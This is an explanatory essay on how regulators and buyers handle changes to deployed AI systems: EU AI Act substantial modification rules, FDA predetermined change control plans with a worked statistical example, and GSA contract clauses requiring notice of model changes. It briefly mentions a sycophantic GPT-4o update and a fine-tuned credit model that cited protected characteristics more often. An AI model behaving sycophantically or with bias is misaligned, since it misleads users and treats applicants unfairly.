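The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 43(4), a system that has passed a conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

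The Act's definition of a substantial modification does not depend on compute. After a small fine-tuning run, the credit-risk assistant that Seth and colleagues tested cited protected characteristics more often. If a lender used a similar system to judge applicants, an unplanned update with that effect could well be a substantial modification, because the Act requires providers to look for and reduce bias. Under Article 25, a customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. A company can therefore be far below the one-third compute threshold for the general-purpose model and still have to reassess the lending system it built on that model.

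For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, the result is a declaration, not a certification. A new assessment would produce new evidence but would not necessarily involve an outside auditor.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Providers therefore need to check which date applies to their system.

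### Changes approved in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the same idea in more detail for medical devices.

A US medical device maker normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and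 risks.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated an early version of this approach with software that monitors intensive-care patients. The software analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on data collected during use, to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

Some invented numbers show how the protocol could work. Let the maker promise, with 95% confidence, that the monitor detects at least 95% of emergencies:

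1. The maker collects recordings of 300 emergencies that it has not used for training, along with recordings of stable patients.
2. It retrains the software and runs the new version on all of them.
3. It releases the new version only if the software misses at most eight emergencies and gives fewer false alarms than the old version did on the same recordings.
4. If the software misses nine or more, the old version stays in service.

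The limit of eight comes from the Clopper–Pearson method. If the true miss rate were 5%, the software would miss 15 of the 300 emergencies on average, and the chance of missing eight or fewer would be 3.4%. The chance of missing nine or fewer would be 6.5%, above the 5% that the maker's promise allows. A sensible protocol would also require new recordings for each retraining.

In the FDA's example, the maker can release the retrained software under the plan if it passes. If the maker also discovers that the software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, the maker can't advertise this without a new review, because the agency never assessed the software for prediction. The European definition would probably also require a new assessment, because the claim changes the system's purpose.

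Under a plan like this, the maker commits to testing each later version against a standard that the regulator approved before anyone knew the results, without claiming that those versions will be safe. Each version gets its own evidence for claim 2, and the maker can't relax the standard after seeing a disappointing score. Levy and Perl's proposal has the same advantage because it fixes the acceptable failure rate before testing begins.

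The approach suits the monitor because doctors can tell afterwards whether a patient was unstable, and because the maker knows what it wants to improve. A chatbot vendor could write a plan for one measurable property, such as the share of weapons requests the model refuses, but a plan covering everything users might ask would be much harder to write.

### Notice to the buyer

A buyer can set requirements by contract without waiting for a law. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, did this for language models in a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the agency adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so it applies before the formal rulemaking that is due to follow. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

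GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of its AI contract clause, would have covered all contracts for AI capabilities. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the narrower final version applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. A chatbot or an agent would qualify, but a contractor's purely internal use of one normally would not.

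The clause requires the contractor to report a material change that makes the model's output materially more biased, weakens its safety guardrails, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The contractor has seven calendar days from identifying such a change to report it (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects the contractor found.

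The trigger is the effect on the output, so it could cover a fault in the serving software that leaves the weights unchanged. But the notice may arrive too late to help. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Anthropic rolled back the faulty serving software for Claude Opus 4.1, within about three days. In both cases, a contractor could have met the deadline after the problem was over. The rule also favors careless contractors, because those that never test their updates will seldom identify anything to report.

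According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the June 2026 draft would have required contractors to give longer notice, at least 30 days, before a material change such as switching to another model provider. Such notice helps a buyer prepare, but it doesn't show whether the replacement works.

Under the final clause, a contractor that discontinues or replaces a model must also make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. A buyer can use this time to run a paired test of the two versions.

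Whether the time is long enough depends on the test. If an expert needs three minutes to judge a reply, 3,000 replies take 150 hours. One person working full time could just about finish in 30 days, but the shorter time allowed for a minor version would require two people. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

The government can run its own automated tests rather than rely on the contractor's results. It can test the system as its employees use it, including the settings and instructions around the model, which reduces the risk of testing one set-up and using another. Will reports that the government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft would have allowed suspension only until the contractor had resolved the problem. An agency that depends on the model for its daily work may hesitate to use that power.

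Software companies had objected to parts of the June draft. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that a company that builds a language model into its product can't impose the government's terms on the model's developer. The final clause makes some allowance for this. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor must report this within five business days of learning of it and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. The time the buyer has for testing then depends on a company with which it may have no contract.

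Commercial notice periods can be longer than the clause's minimum. In Zava's example, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to run tests, to shut down on the same day. A buyer that kept its prompts and grading rules only in Evals would have had to rebuild its test while trying to evaluate a new model.

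BSA also wanted the government to check models for bias with widely available methods instead of its own undisclosed standards. Contractors can fairly complain if they can't find out what standard they must meet. An agency can address most of that complaint by publishing the standard and the grading rules, while keeping the test prompts private so developers can't tune their models to them.
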